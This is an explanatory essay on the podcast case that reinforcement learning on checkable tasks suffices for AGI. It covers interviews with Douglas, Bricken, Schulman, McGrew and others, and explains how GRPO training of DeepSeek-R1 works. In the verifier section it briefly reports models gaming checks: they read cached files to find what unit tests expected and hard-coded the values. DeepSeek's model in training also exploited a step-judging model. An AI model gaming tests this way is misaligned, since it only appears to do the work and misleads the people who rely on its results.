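# The Podcast Case That Reinforcement Learning on Checkable Tasks Is Enough for Near-Term AGI

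## The interviews and the ideas behind them

In 2024 and 2025, some researchers at the companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, went on podcasts and made versions of the same argument. They thought their companies already had the main method they needed to automate most office work, and could get there within a few years by scaling it up. The method is reinforcement learning (RL): a model tries a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL is decades old, but in 2024 AI companies got it to work well on language models for tasks whose results a computer can check, such as maths problems and computer programs. The plan was to do the same with longer and longer tasks, until they resembled jobs.

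The fullest statement of the case is *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), an interview that Dwarkesh Patel released on his podcast on 22 May 2025. His guests were Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the range of intellectual work that people do. The speakers in this debate don't share a more exact definition. A month later, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, appeared on Sequoia Capital's podcast in *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025). He predicted that people looking back from 2035 would find no fundamental idea behind AI progress that researchers did not already have, but he left open whether the result would count as AGI. In this debate, "enough" means that no further fundamental idea is needed, though McGrew expected refining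 the existing ones to be extremely hard.

### Pre-training, human feedback and checkable tasks

Pre-training is the first stage of training. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the creation of ChatGPT, described it to Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024). The developer trains the model on a very large body of text and code, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model has to assign a probability to every possible continuation. The resulting model can imitate nearly any kind of web page, but it is not yet much use to someone who wants a question answered.

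Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned these imitators into assistants. Typically, people pick the better of two answers to the same request, and training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they pick. Schulman said the aim shifts from copying the web to producing output that humans like and find useful. But people can like a wrong answer. Douglas told Patel that humans are rather bad at judging which answer is better, partly because length sways them, and that RLHF therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better at difficult problems.

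RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human opinion with an objective check, such as whether the model got the correct answer to a maths problem, or whether its program runs and passes its unit tests (small automatic checks that programmers write for their own code). Whatever does the checking is called the verifier. It is usually a program, but it can also be a marking scheme or a second model.

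An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the score. If the task is to fix a bug in a piece of software, the episode starts with a description of the bug. The model reads some files, edits them, runs the code, perhaps revises its edits, and eventually stops. The verifier then runs the tests and scores the model 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. Developers package the task, the tools and the verifier together as an RL environment, and they train the model on a great many of these environments. The final score may be the only feedback the model gets for the whole episode, whereas in pre-training, as Bricken pointed out, every token provides some signal.

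Programming and mathematics came first because most of the verifiers they needed already existed. Douglas gave writing a great essay as an example of a task with no test to run. Even good verifiers can be gamed. Douglas described models that searched cached files to find out what a unit test was checking, then wrote the expected values into their code. Douglas still thought these scores were much closer to the truth than human preferences, which seems fair, but a model can pass the tests without doing the work.

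Episodes also vary widely in length. A competition maths problem might take a good student an hour, while a software project takes a team weeks and its success is much harder to define. The podcast case depends on extending episodes from the first kind of task to the second while still having a verifier.

### How the case took shape

Fourteen months before the main interview, Douglas and Bricken had talked to Patel about why there were so few useful agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by taking actions as well as replying to messages. Douglas was then working on Google's Gemini models. Bricken was already at Anthropic, working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), Patel suggested that agents had not taken off because models couldn't stay with a task for hours or weeks. Douglas instead blamed a shortage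 of "nines of reliability". A job made of many steps fails if any step fails, so 90% success on each step is far too low, but 99% might be enough. The remedy he mentioned in that exchange was the next increase in model size, not RL.

Schulman, still at OpenAI, proposed a different solution that May. Most training data at the time consisted of single steps, such as a suggestion for one function or a reply to one message. Schulman expected OpenAI to train more on longer projects, by RL among other means, and thought there were many easy gains because hardly anyone had tried. Schulman thought that within one or two years a model might take high-level instructions and carry out a whole coding project, writing the files and testing them itself, but hedged this forecast heavily. When Patel asked whether such training would produce something like a human colleague straight away, Schulman said other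 deficits would probably turn up, but couldn't say which.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of what people came to call reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and RL trains it to make that chain useful. McGrew illustrated the need for this on Sequoia Capital's podcast by pointing out that most people need scratch paper to multiply two five-digit numbers. Pre-training could not supply much of this scratch work because people mostly publish their conclusions and keep the thinking in their heads, so the model had to learn how to think on its own. McGrew said OpenAI had started developing the idea in earnest in 2021.

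The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and a paper on how it had trained the model. Google and Anthropic also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI. By April 2025 OpenAI had o3, which could use tools in the middle of its chain of thought. McGrew said that OpenAI had wanted o1 to do this too, and that the delay was a matter of implementation. This must have encouraged people inside the labs, because six months of engineering on an obvious improvement had produced a much better model.

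Douglas returned to Patel's podcast in May 2025, now at Anthropic and working on scaling up RL, and said that RL in language models "has finally worked". The conclusive demonstrations were in competitive programming and maths, Douglas said, while long-running agents were only taking their "first stumbling steps". Douglas also now thought that reliability was probably not the main thing holding agents back, because they struggled when a task was sprawling or vague but did well when someone could give them a good feedback loop. Bricken disagreed and still thought the main problem was reliability.

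Making models bigger might be enough if they lack reliability, but if they lack feedback, progress depends on how much of the world's work people can turn into tasks with a verifier.

Douglas also predicted that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would become able to do close to a day of a junior engineer's work.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that predicted timelines to AGI became much shorter in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and then in the second half of the year grew longer than they had been before those models came out. The later interviews in the series took place during this shift in opinion outside the labs, and several guests were plainly arguing against it.

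In Latent Space's *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI* (2025), OpenAI's president spoke in August about why RL was still scaling. OpenAI had released GPT-5 within the previous two weeks, as Ivers noted in *Two Interviews with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, so the conversation was partly a product launch. In September two more OpenAI leaders, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, spoke with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025). They discussed why RL "keeps surprising skeptics" and OpenAI's larger bet, an automated researcher that comes up with new ideas.

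The MAD Podcast, hosted by the venture investor Matt Turck, released three of the interviews in October 2025. Douglas appeared first, in *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025), just as Anthropic was promoting a new coding model. The interview covered coding sessions that ran for 30 hours and the prospect of human-level performance on most computer tasks within two or three years. The 30-hour sessions suggest that Schulman's forecast of 17 months earlier had been about right. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI, who had been in the core group behind o1 and o3, followed in *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025) and looked back on o1 as a technology demonstration that was good at puzzles. The last guest was Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, who had earlier worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and MuZero at Google DeepMind. Schrittwieser had written a widely read post accusing sceptics of misreading exponential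 growth, and defended it in *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?* (2025).

| Date | Guests and their positions at the time | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | Sholto Douglas (Google), Trenton Bricken (Anthropic) | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast |
| 15 May 2024 | John Schulman (co-founder, OpenAI) | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast |
| 22 May 2025 | Sholto Douglas, Trenton Bricken (both Anthropic) | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast |
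| 17 June 2025 | Bob McGrew (had left OpenAI) | Stephanie Zhan and Sonya Huang, Training Data |
| 15 August 2025 | Greg Brockman (president, OpenAI) | swyx and Alessio Fanelli, Latent Space |
| 25 September 2025 | Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist, OpenAI), Mark Chen (chief research officer, OpenAI) | Anjney Midha and Sarah Wang, The a16z Show |
| 2 October 2025 | Sholto Douglas (Anthropic) | Matt Turck, The MAD Podcast |
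| 16 October 2025 | Jerry Tworek (vice-president of research, OpenAI) | Matt Turck, The MAD Podcast |
| 23 October 2025 | Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic) | Matt Turck, The MAD Podcast |

Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 to explore research that was hard to do there, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. His new company, Core Automation, aims to develop learning algorithms that go beyond both pre-training and RL, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. That aim counts slightly against the view that existing methods are enough, though a founder has every reason to promise something new. Schulman is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company.

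Douglas, who is still at Anthropic, said in a 2026 podcast with the investor Joe Lonsdale that models had gone in 18 months from needing constant checking to doing one or two days' work alone, like a junior member of the team. The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published an account of the conversation, *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). By Douglas's account, the May 2025 prediction came true more or less on schedule, though Douglas made that prediction and is not an independent judge of it.

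### Why the argument is on podcasts

Although the argument is consequential, it exists mainly in interviews, most likely because the companies stopped publishing the relevant research in any detail. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that people outside the leading labs were probably no longer seeing the new ideas in reasoning, and he remembered reading academic papers and recognising things that OpenAI had found long before. Outsiders can't read the experiments behind these researchers' expectations. The next best source is a two- or three-hour interview, particularly when the host knows the field well enough to object.

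The interviews are far from the best possible evidence of what the labs are doing. In May 2025 Patel asked whether developers would have to build a special environment for every skill. Douglas explained the trade-off between paying people to build them and spending more on computing power, but declined to say where the labs stood on it. Patel seems to have concluded that guests from more open companies can speak more freely. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he brought Schulman back with two other researchers and remarked that guests from "somewhat open-ish" companies "can actually say things on the record".

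The hosts have interests too. Three of the five shows in the table have hosts from venture capital firms (Sequoia, a16z, and FirstMark, where Turck is a managing director). These hosts can still ask hard questions, but their business is finding AI companies worth backing.

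## What the researchers claimed

None of the researchers set out the case as a list of steps. Pieced together from what Douglas and Bricken told Patel in May 2025, it runs roughly like this:

1. Given a clean score, RL can bring a language model to expert level at a task.
2. Spending more computing power on RL extends these gains.
3. Developers can lengthen the tasks from minutes to days.
4. The skill spreads to work beyond maths and programming, or developers can build checks for that work too.
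5. Office work consists of tasks like these.
6. Where the skill doesn't spread, it still pays to train models on each task separately.

Conclusion: AI companies can automate most office work within a few years, using methods they already have.

### What each premise asserts

Douglas made a strong but conditional claim for premise 1, saying that RL could deliver "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop". Douglas distinguished how intellectually difficult a task is from how long it takes, and claimed proof only for difficulty. Douglas also told Patel that researchers could teach a model more or less anything if they had a clean enough signal, but that there was no evidence that models learn as fast as people do. The premise is therefore about how good a model eventually gets, and leaves open how many attempts and how much money that takes.

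Premise 2 looked promising in mid-2025 because the labs were still spending far less on RL than on pre-training and could increase it quickly. McGrew agreed, but he told Sequoia Capital that a new technique comes with an "overhang" of available improvements, and that progress in reasoning would slow as researchers used these up. A forecast of AGI within a few years therefore depends on the overhang lasting that long.

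On premise 3, Douglas expected the labs to lengthen their training tasks a great deal over the next year or two. At the extreme, a model might be given a goal like "make money on the internet", which would require a whole hierarchy of skills but be very easy to score. For this reason, Douglas thought longer tasks are in some ways easier to judge, provided that the model sometimes succeeds and so has something to learn from.

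Premise 4 contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that training models on some tasks makes them better at others. McGrew said that working on maths makes a model better at legal reasoning. Douglas compared RL in 2025 to the days of GPT-2, when a model was good at whatever its developers had specially trained it for, and expected broad training to make models more evenly capable, as it had by GPT-4. Bricken was more cautious and said that one habit learned through RL, backing out of a dead end and trying another approach, was not yet generalising "incredibly well". The second claim is that developers may be able to write marking schemes for work that has no single right answer. Either claim is consistent with Yann Dubois's account in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. Dubois, an OpenAI researcher, said the company's emphasis had moved from competitions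 to being useful to users by May 2026, but still thought the "last mile" in each industry was often the biggest challenge.

Premise 5 got the thinnest defence, and the three speakers, who all work in or around AI, are not an obvious source of knowledge about ordinary office jobs such as those in a claims department. Patel objected that a real job brings interruptions, changing requirements and competing priorities, but admitted he was reasoning in the abstract about what jobs involve. Bricken joked, "What are normal people's jobs?" When the conversation turned to how rarely workers get feedback, Douglas recalled once asking Patel whether he had ever worked at a job. The serious reply was that employees get plenty of feedback without noticing, for example in weekly meetings with a manager. Douglas also saw no fundamental difference between using ordinary office software and writing code, except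 that office software is slightly harder to turn into a feedback loop.

### The fallback

Premise 6 covers the possibility that skill doesn't spread to untrained tasks. It came up almost by accident, during a long exchange about tax returns. Patel asked whether a model would be able to do his taxes by itself within a year. Douglas didn't think anyone could put much trust in the result, but said one person-month of effort would solve the problem. When Patel moved the date to the end of 2026, Douglas still said it depended on whether someone at a lab cared enough to train a model on the tax code. Patel, somewhat surprised, asked whether models would still be unable to do things nobody had explicitly trained them to do.

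A model whose skills spread widely shouldn't need a project devoted to taxes. Bricken thought a model could probably manage without one, and that giving it access to all of Patel's accounts was the harder problem. But Douglas kept returning to whether somebody would do the work, which is an appeal to premise 6.

Later in the interview, Bricken said that if AI progress stalled completely and models remained uneven, with no general intelligence, it would still be worth collecting the data for each office job. Bricken held that this would be true even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed because the salaries at stake are so large.

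But the fallback covers only half of premise 4. If skill doesn't spread but developers can check the work, they can train on each task in turn. If they can't check the work either, they have no score to train on and would have to train the model to imitate people instead. Douglas had something like this in mind when he imagined pre-training on "every screen in America", which would let a model start RL with a much better idea of how office work goes. That would need a collection of recordings far beyond the existing internet.

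The fallback of separate training also does nothing to support the other premises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 a 90% chance each and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If this person gives premise 4 an 80% chance, the whole argument has about a 52% chance without the fallback. If separate training has a 70% chance of working when skill fails to spread, the chance that at least one route works rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94%, but the chance for the whole argument rises only to about 62%. The real premises are surely correlated, so these totals are probably too low for someone with those beliefs. But neither route helps if office work mostly doesn't consist of tasks like these.

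### Three different conclusions

People can accept the premises and still disagree about what follows, because the researchers drew at least three conclusions.

| Conclusion | What it depends on | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs no further breakthrough (McGrew, and more loosely Tworek) | Premises 1 to 4, with skill really spreading, and far beyond office work | None for AGI; McGrew's prediction about ideas runs to 2035 |
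| A drop-in office worker is coming soon (Douglas) | Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5, plus either 4 or 6; the system must also cope when the job changes | "Very likely" by May 2027, "almost overdetermined" by May 2030 |
| Existing algorithms could automate office work, given enough data (Bricken and Douglas) | Premises 1, 5 and 6, with modest versions of 2 and 3 | By May 2030 |

McGrew made the boldest claim about ideas, predicting that the current ones would hold up over the next decade. He described AI as a stool with three legs: transformers (the neural network design behind most large language models), scaled-up pre-training, and reasoning, with the ability to handle images and other media developing alongside them. He told Sequoia Capital that when OpenAI had just trained GPT-3 in 2020, the roadmap was already fairly obvious to the people in the room. They would scale up to GPT-4, add images,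 and end with a model that could use a computer, and they were starting to experiment with letting models do more computation before answering. It took years, but he thought the ideas had held up. He added that he hoped he was wrong about the next decade, because that would be a lot more fun.

This is decent evidence that a small group at OpenAI could predict five years ahead, but weaker evidence about the ten years after that. People also tend to remember the plans that worked.

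The claim is also ambiguous, because it depends on what counts as a new idea. McGrew treated tool use as an obvious improvement, but *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a collection of AI leaders' remarks on this question, lists it with reasoning models as a major new advance since GPT-4. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thought AGI might need "one or two big innovations". If someone invents a good way for models to learn on the job, Hassabis could call it one of those innovations, and McGrew could call it a refinement of reasoning.

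Patel compared language models to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, which might have inspired the same confidence in 2017. AlphaZero seemed to have many of the right ingredients, he pointed out, yet it was not a "baby AGI" that only needed a little more of something, and he asked why language models were any different. Douglas answered that board games suit RL unusually well. In the real world, a system has to understand language and how things work before it can earn any reward, and language models can reach that "first rung" while AlphaZero could not. That seems to me a good explanation of why language models are the better starting point, but it doesn't rule out that they lack something else needed later on.

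Tworek's position in October 2025 was close to McGrew's but weaker. In its episode description, the MAD Podcast raised the question of whether pre-training plus RL could be the path to AGI. Kowalski, in *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, reported that Tworek considered both essential, because neither succeeds without the other, and rejected the view that pure RL was the only way. Tworek thought OpenAI was on the right track and expected it to add complex new components without overturning the existing design. Three months later, Tworek left OpenAI to look for other ways of learning.

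Douglas's forecast of a drop-in worker concerns when it will arrive, and allows for any number of breakthroughs along the way. If a lab discovered a new learning method in 2026 and used it to build the worker, Douglas would be right and McGrew wrong. If the worker needed no new idea but the engineering took until 2034, McGrew would be right and Douglas wrong. Douglas presented the worker as the least that we are "almost guaranteed to get" across a range of stranger futures.

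By "overdetermined", Douglas probably meant the usual thing, that there is more than one sufficient cause. The worker arrives if skill spreads, and if it doesn't, companies still have five years to train models job by job. The two-year forecast looks much more dependent on skill spreading, because it's hard to see how anyone could build training tasks for most office jobs by May 2027. But "almost overdetermined" is too strong, because the two routes share most of their premises. Even if one route were certain to work, 95% confidence overall would require almost 99% confidence in each of the four shared premises, assuming they were independent.

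The third conclusion depends least on future research. Bricken and Douglas considered a case in which algorithms stop improving but companies keep collecting data and training new models. A year earlier, Schulman had made a stronger assumption, telling Patel that people would find many more uses for AI even if the models themselves were frozen. But he was talking only about wider use, whereas Bricken and Douglas meant that humans would no longer do most office work. Their claim needs only modest versions of premises 2 and 3 because companies could break jobs into shorter pieces that suit the models, which a drop-in worker by definition shouldn't require. This is logically the weakest of the three conclusions, but the change it describes would still be one of the largest economic changes in history.

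### What the speakers meant by AGI

In the May 2025 interview, neither Douglas nor Bricken defined AGI. Douglas spoke of "human-level intelligence" in a few years, but otherwise mostly talked about the office worker, a standard an employer could recognise.

Schulman took his standard from his host, Patel, who described a model that is as good to work with as a human colleague, where "you can tell them to go do stuff and they go get it done". Schulman answered in the same terms, describing a "fully functional colleague". McGrew talked about creating more and more intelligence but did not commit himself to the word AGI. According to Kowalski, Tworek remarked that someone from ten years ago might call today's ChatGPT AGI. He also discussed a far higher bar, models that improve themselves without much human help, and was reluctant to say when they would arrive.

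OpenAI's Pachocki used a mainly economic definition of AGI, according to The Decoder, which noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had reportedly agreed on their own financial measure, a return of $100 billion. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that if you eyeball the rate of improvement, "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". This extrapolation produces a date without any of the six premises, but how clear the prediction is depends on what "there" means.

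A system could easily earn $100 billion without being anyone's idea of a colleague.

### A worker who can't take up new tasks

A company might list forty tasks that make up an accounts job, such as matching invoices to orders and chasing late payments, and have a developer train an AI assistant until it does them all as well as an experienced clerk. If the company then bought a smaller firm with a different ledger system and unusual discount practices, a human clerk would ask a few questions, make some mistakes and learn the new work in a fortnight. The assistant couldn't learn it until the developer built training for it.

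RL more or less suffices in this case if the question is whether existing algorithms can automate office work. The assistant does the work on the list, and the company pays for more training when the list changes. How well this works depends on how often the list changes and how quickly developers can respond.

I don't think the assistant is a drop-in worker. Most office jobs involve taking on whatever comes up, including many whose written descriptions don't mention it. Someone now has to keep the list, notice when it is out of date and order the training, so the company has redesigned the job around the machine. The assistant isn't AGI by the colleague standard either, however many tasks are on the list, though it might still pass an economic test.

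Douglas knew about this gap and told Patel that learning on the job would be preferable. He expected to see it start within a year or two. Patel was less sure, and complained that models forget everything at the end of a session. At the time, models could only write notes to themselves and read them again later. Douglas considered it an open question whether notes would be enough or whether training would have to change the model itself for each user. He left this large question open even though he described the drop-in worker as almost overdetermined.

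Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the gap much more weight. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel summed up his guest's position as he understood it. Language models can't learn on the job, so companies will need a new architecture however far they scale the models. On that view, training on more tasks would not solve the problem, no matter how many were added.

But the hard case may be weaker than it looks. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that a model has to learn during a long task, because nobody can complete that many steps without a memory that changes along the way. If so, premise 3 already includes some of the ability to learn that the accounts assistant lacks. A model that can spend three weeks on an unfamiliar project has presumably learned how the project works, and it might learn the new ledger system in the same way. That doesn't mean it would still know the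 system the following month.

### Schulman's reservations

Schulman's interview is useful because he believed much of the argument before there was much evidence for it, but was still careful about where it led. He told Patel to expect "miscellaneous deficits" even after training on long tasks, which would cause models to get stuck or make worse decisions than people. When Patel pressed him for examples, he suggested human experts may have better taste or deal better with ambiguity. He also mentioned mundane obstacles, such as models being unable to operate the software or lacking permission to use it, and thought most of these wouldn't last long.

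Schulman also thought something was missing in how models learn. Training produces a single model meant to do everything, while anything the model learns in a conversation is lost afterwards, and researchers had done little work on approaches between the two. He thought very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) had removed much of the incentive to try. He expected the need to become clear once people worked on longer tasks, and thought they would probably want further training as well as long contexts. He was describing the accounts assistant's problem a year before Douglas and Bricken discussed it.

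When Patel suggested that OpenAI should be planning for the possibility of AGI very soon, Schulman said that would be reasonable. He didn't think AGI would come the next year, but he said it could come in two or three years. If it came much sooner than expected, he thought developers might want to slow down training and deployment until they were sure they could handle it safely, which would probably take some agreement between the companies.

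Someone can think that long-task training will probably leave several problems unsolved and still plan for AGI within three years. If they aren't sure what the problems are, they can't rule out that the problems are small, and a modest chance of AGI that soon is reason enough to have a plan. When asked for the median date at which AI would replace him in his own job, Schulman said maybe five years, which would be May 2029.

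## How training on checkable answers works

The researchers' first premise is that RL can bring a language model to expert level at a task if its answers can be scored cleanly. OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about how they train for this, but DeepSeek described its method in detail. The fullest account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper with a long technical supplement. *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first appeared in DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

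The American labs probably use something a little different from GRPO, which is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less computation. OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) expected the big labs to stay with their own private versions of it. This Patel writes the newsletter SemiAnalysis and is not the podcast host. In both algorithms, the model makes several attempts at a question, the attempts are scored, and training makes the better ones more likely.

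### One training step

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying only RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model that had not yet been turned into an assistant. In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions, 16 times each. A language model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts at a question differ. Some may go wrong early, and others may reach the right answer by different routes.

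A program then scored every attempt, giving 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. For a maths problem, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where the program could find it. The model also earned a score for layout by putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but neither score depended on the quality of the reasoning.

Next comes the comparison that gives GRPO its name. A score of 1 means little on a question the model always gets right and a lot on one it nearly always gets wrong, so the algorithm measures each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. The result is the attempt's advantage:

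advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, because the algorithm reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer.

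Finally, training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token it is likely to produce next. The update makes each token in a successful attempt slightly more likely in that context, and each token in a failed attempt slightly less likely, in proportion to the advantage. To keep the model from changing too much, the algorithm limits how much credit it gives for moving away from the model that produced the attempts. It also penalises drift from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. Then the model attempts the next 32 questions.

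PPO needs a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. The critic is usually about as large as the model in training, so GRPO saves a lot of memory by using the group average instead. However, GRPO needs more attempts per question, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. In DeepSeek's own test on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning, which suggests that GRPO is a good way to save money but probably not the reason this kind of training works.

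### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so in practice programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, as in the version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing about the problem. In R1-Zero's training, eight failed attempts might still have differed in layout, so the model could have learned from them how to lay out its answers.

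Useful questions are therefore those the model gets right some of the time, and they are harder to collect than they seem. China's Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of training its Qwen model. But Patel and AJ point out that each question had to be as hard as possible but still answerable by the model, and that finding such questions takes a great many trial runs.

The method also assigns credit crudely. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, and all of them share one advantage. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it, and still gets the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. This should mostly average out, because mistakes are more common in failed attempts, but only over many attempts.

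Patel, the podcast host, thought this looked unlike human learning, because someone who fails at a maths problem can often see where they got stuck and do better next time. Bricken wasn't convinced, because people often need feedback on the steps too. He recalled being lost in undergraduate proofs until a teaching assistant pointed out where he had gone wrong.

DeepSeek tried to supply that feedback by scoring individual steps, but abandoned the approach. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to judge, and when a second model judged them, the model in training learned to exploit it. R1-Zero instead learned from final answers, making about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. *DeepSeek-R1* estimates the cost at about $202,000, assuming $2 an hour for each chip and excluding the base model. At that price, a lab can afford inefficient training, at least when each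 attempt is short and a program can mark it.

### AlphaZero and the first rung

Patel asked why language models should be any closer to AGI than AlphaZero was, relaying an objection from two earlier podcast guests, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Douglas's reply about the first rung is easier to assess if you know how the algorithm works.

When AlphaZero plays itself, one side wins, draws aside. Even two terrible players therefore produce a success and a failure to learn from. Fixing a bug is different, because a program that types random characters will never pass the tests, and a billion failures contain no hint of what to try next. The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt and n is the number of attempts. With DeepSeek's 16 attempts, it falls off quickly:

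| Chance of success on each attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% |

The top row uses R1-Zero's average score at the start of training on the maths exam that DeepSeek used as its main test. Real questions vary in difficulty, so fewer groups would have been useful than the table shows, but the model still had plenty to learn from at the start. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would need about 62,500 groups to produce one success. Pre-training moves a model up the table by raising its success rate before RL begins.

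Douglas said the learning curves in RL papers from around 2017 stay flat for a long time while the system learns the basic mechanics of its world, and then rise sharply. Curves for language models don't have this flat stretch. Douglas thought some of their quick early gains came from simple habits, such as formatting the answer properly and backing out of dead ends, so a steep start doesn't prove much deeper learning. Bricken made a similar point about RLHF, saying that before roughly GPT-3 or GPT-4, models couldn't write coherently enough for people to give useful feedback on what was good.

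DeepSeek's failures are some of the best evidence for this reply. The company first tried RL on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights). Neither improved meaningfully on the maths exam. Their answers grew longer but repetitive, and the models couldn't make use of the extra length. The same approach worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more.

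A model's earlier training seems to matter at least as much as its size. In another experiment, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which then scored 22.3% on the exam, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the results, lists another 7-billion-parameter model, from Xiaomi, at 56.4% after RL on its own base model. DeepSeek noted that V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that base models sometimes check their own work before any RL, and that strengthening this behaviour requires a strong base model. Whether RL can go beyond what the base model could already do is a separate dispute.

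DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's method of searching through a tree of possible moves. But while chess has a fairly well-defined set of moves, the number of possible continuations of a text grows exponentially, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough model to judge half-finished answers. The language models succeeded with a simpler method than AlphaZero's, and their knowledge from pre-training compensated for the lack of tree search.

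AlphaZero had an advantage that language models lack. It played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did and the games never became too easy or impossibly hard. A language model trains on questions that somebody has to supply. It stops learning once it gets them all right, and it learns nothing from the next batch if those questions are far too hard. Each new kind of work therefore needs questions easy enough for the model to start learning from, then harder ones that are still within its reach.

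### The results of 2024 and 2025

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. Every answer is a number, so the exam is well suited to this kind of training. During RL, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The survey of reproductions gives the final average as 71.0%, the figure people cited in early 2025. After training, R1-Zero scored much higher than the average human entrant.

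This is the cleanest public evidence for the first premise because it compares the same model at different points in training. DeepSeek showed R1-Zero no worked solutions by humans. The training questions included 26,000 maths problems, along with programming, science and logic questions, all of which a program could mark. By the end, the model was writing much longer answers, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues call this change in word frequency an "aha moment", and the model was also going back over its work more often and getting more answers right.

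Part of the gain comes from letting the model reason at greater length. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200. But extra computation alone does little for a model that hasn't learned to use it. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model before o1, scored 9.3% on the exam with single attempts and only 13.4% when graded on its most common answer from 64 attempts. Independent attempts can't build on one another, and if a model makes the same mistake in most of them, its most common answer will be wrong.

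R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and scored 46.6% on an instruction-following test, against 86.1% for DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot. To make the released model, R1, usable, DeepSeek added readable examples, a second round of training on about 800,000 selected samples, and some RL on human-like preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 exam, barely more than R1-Zero, so RL on checkable answers had supplied most of the mathematical skill. It scored 75% on the 2025 exam, which did not exist when DeepSeek trained it. On the programming contest site Codeforces, R1 was rated 2,029, ahead of about 96% of human competitors, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero.

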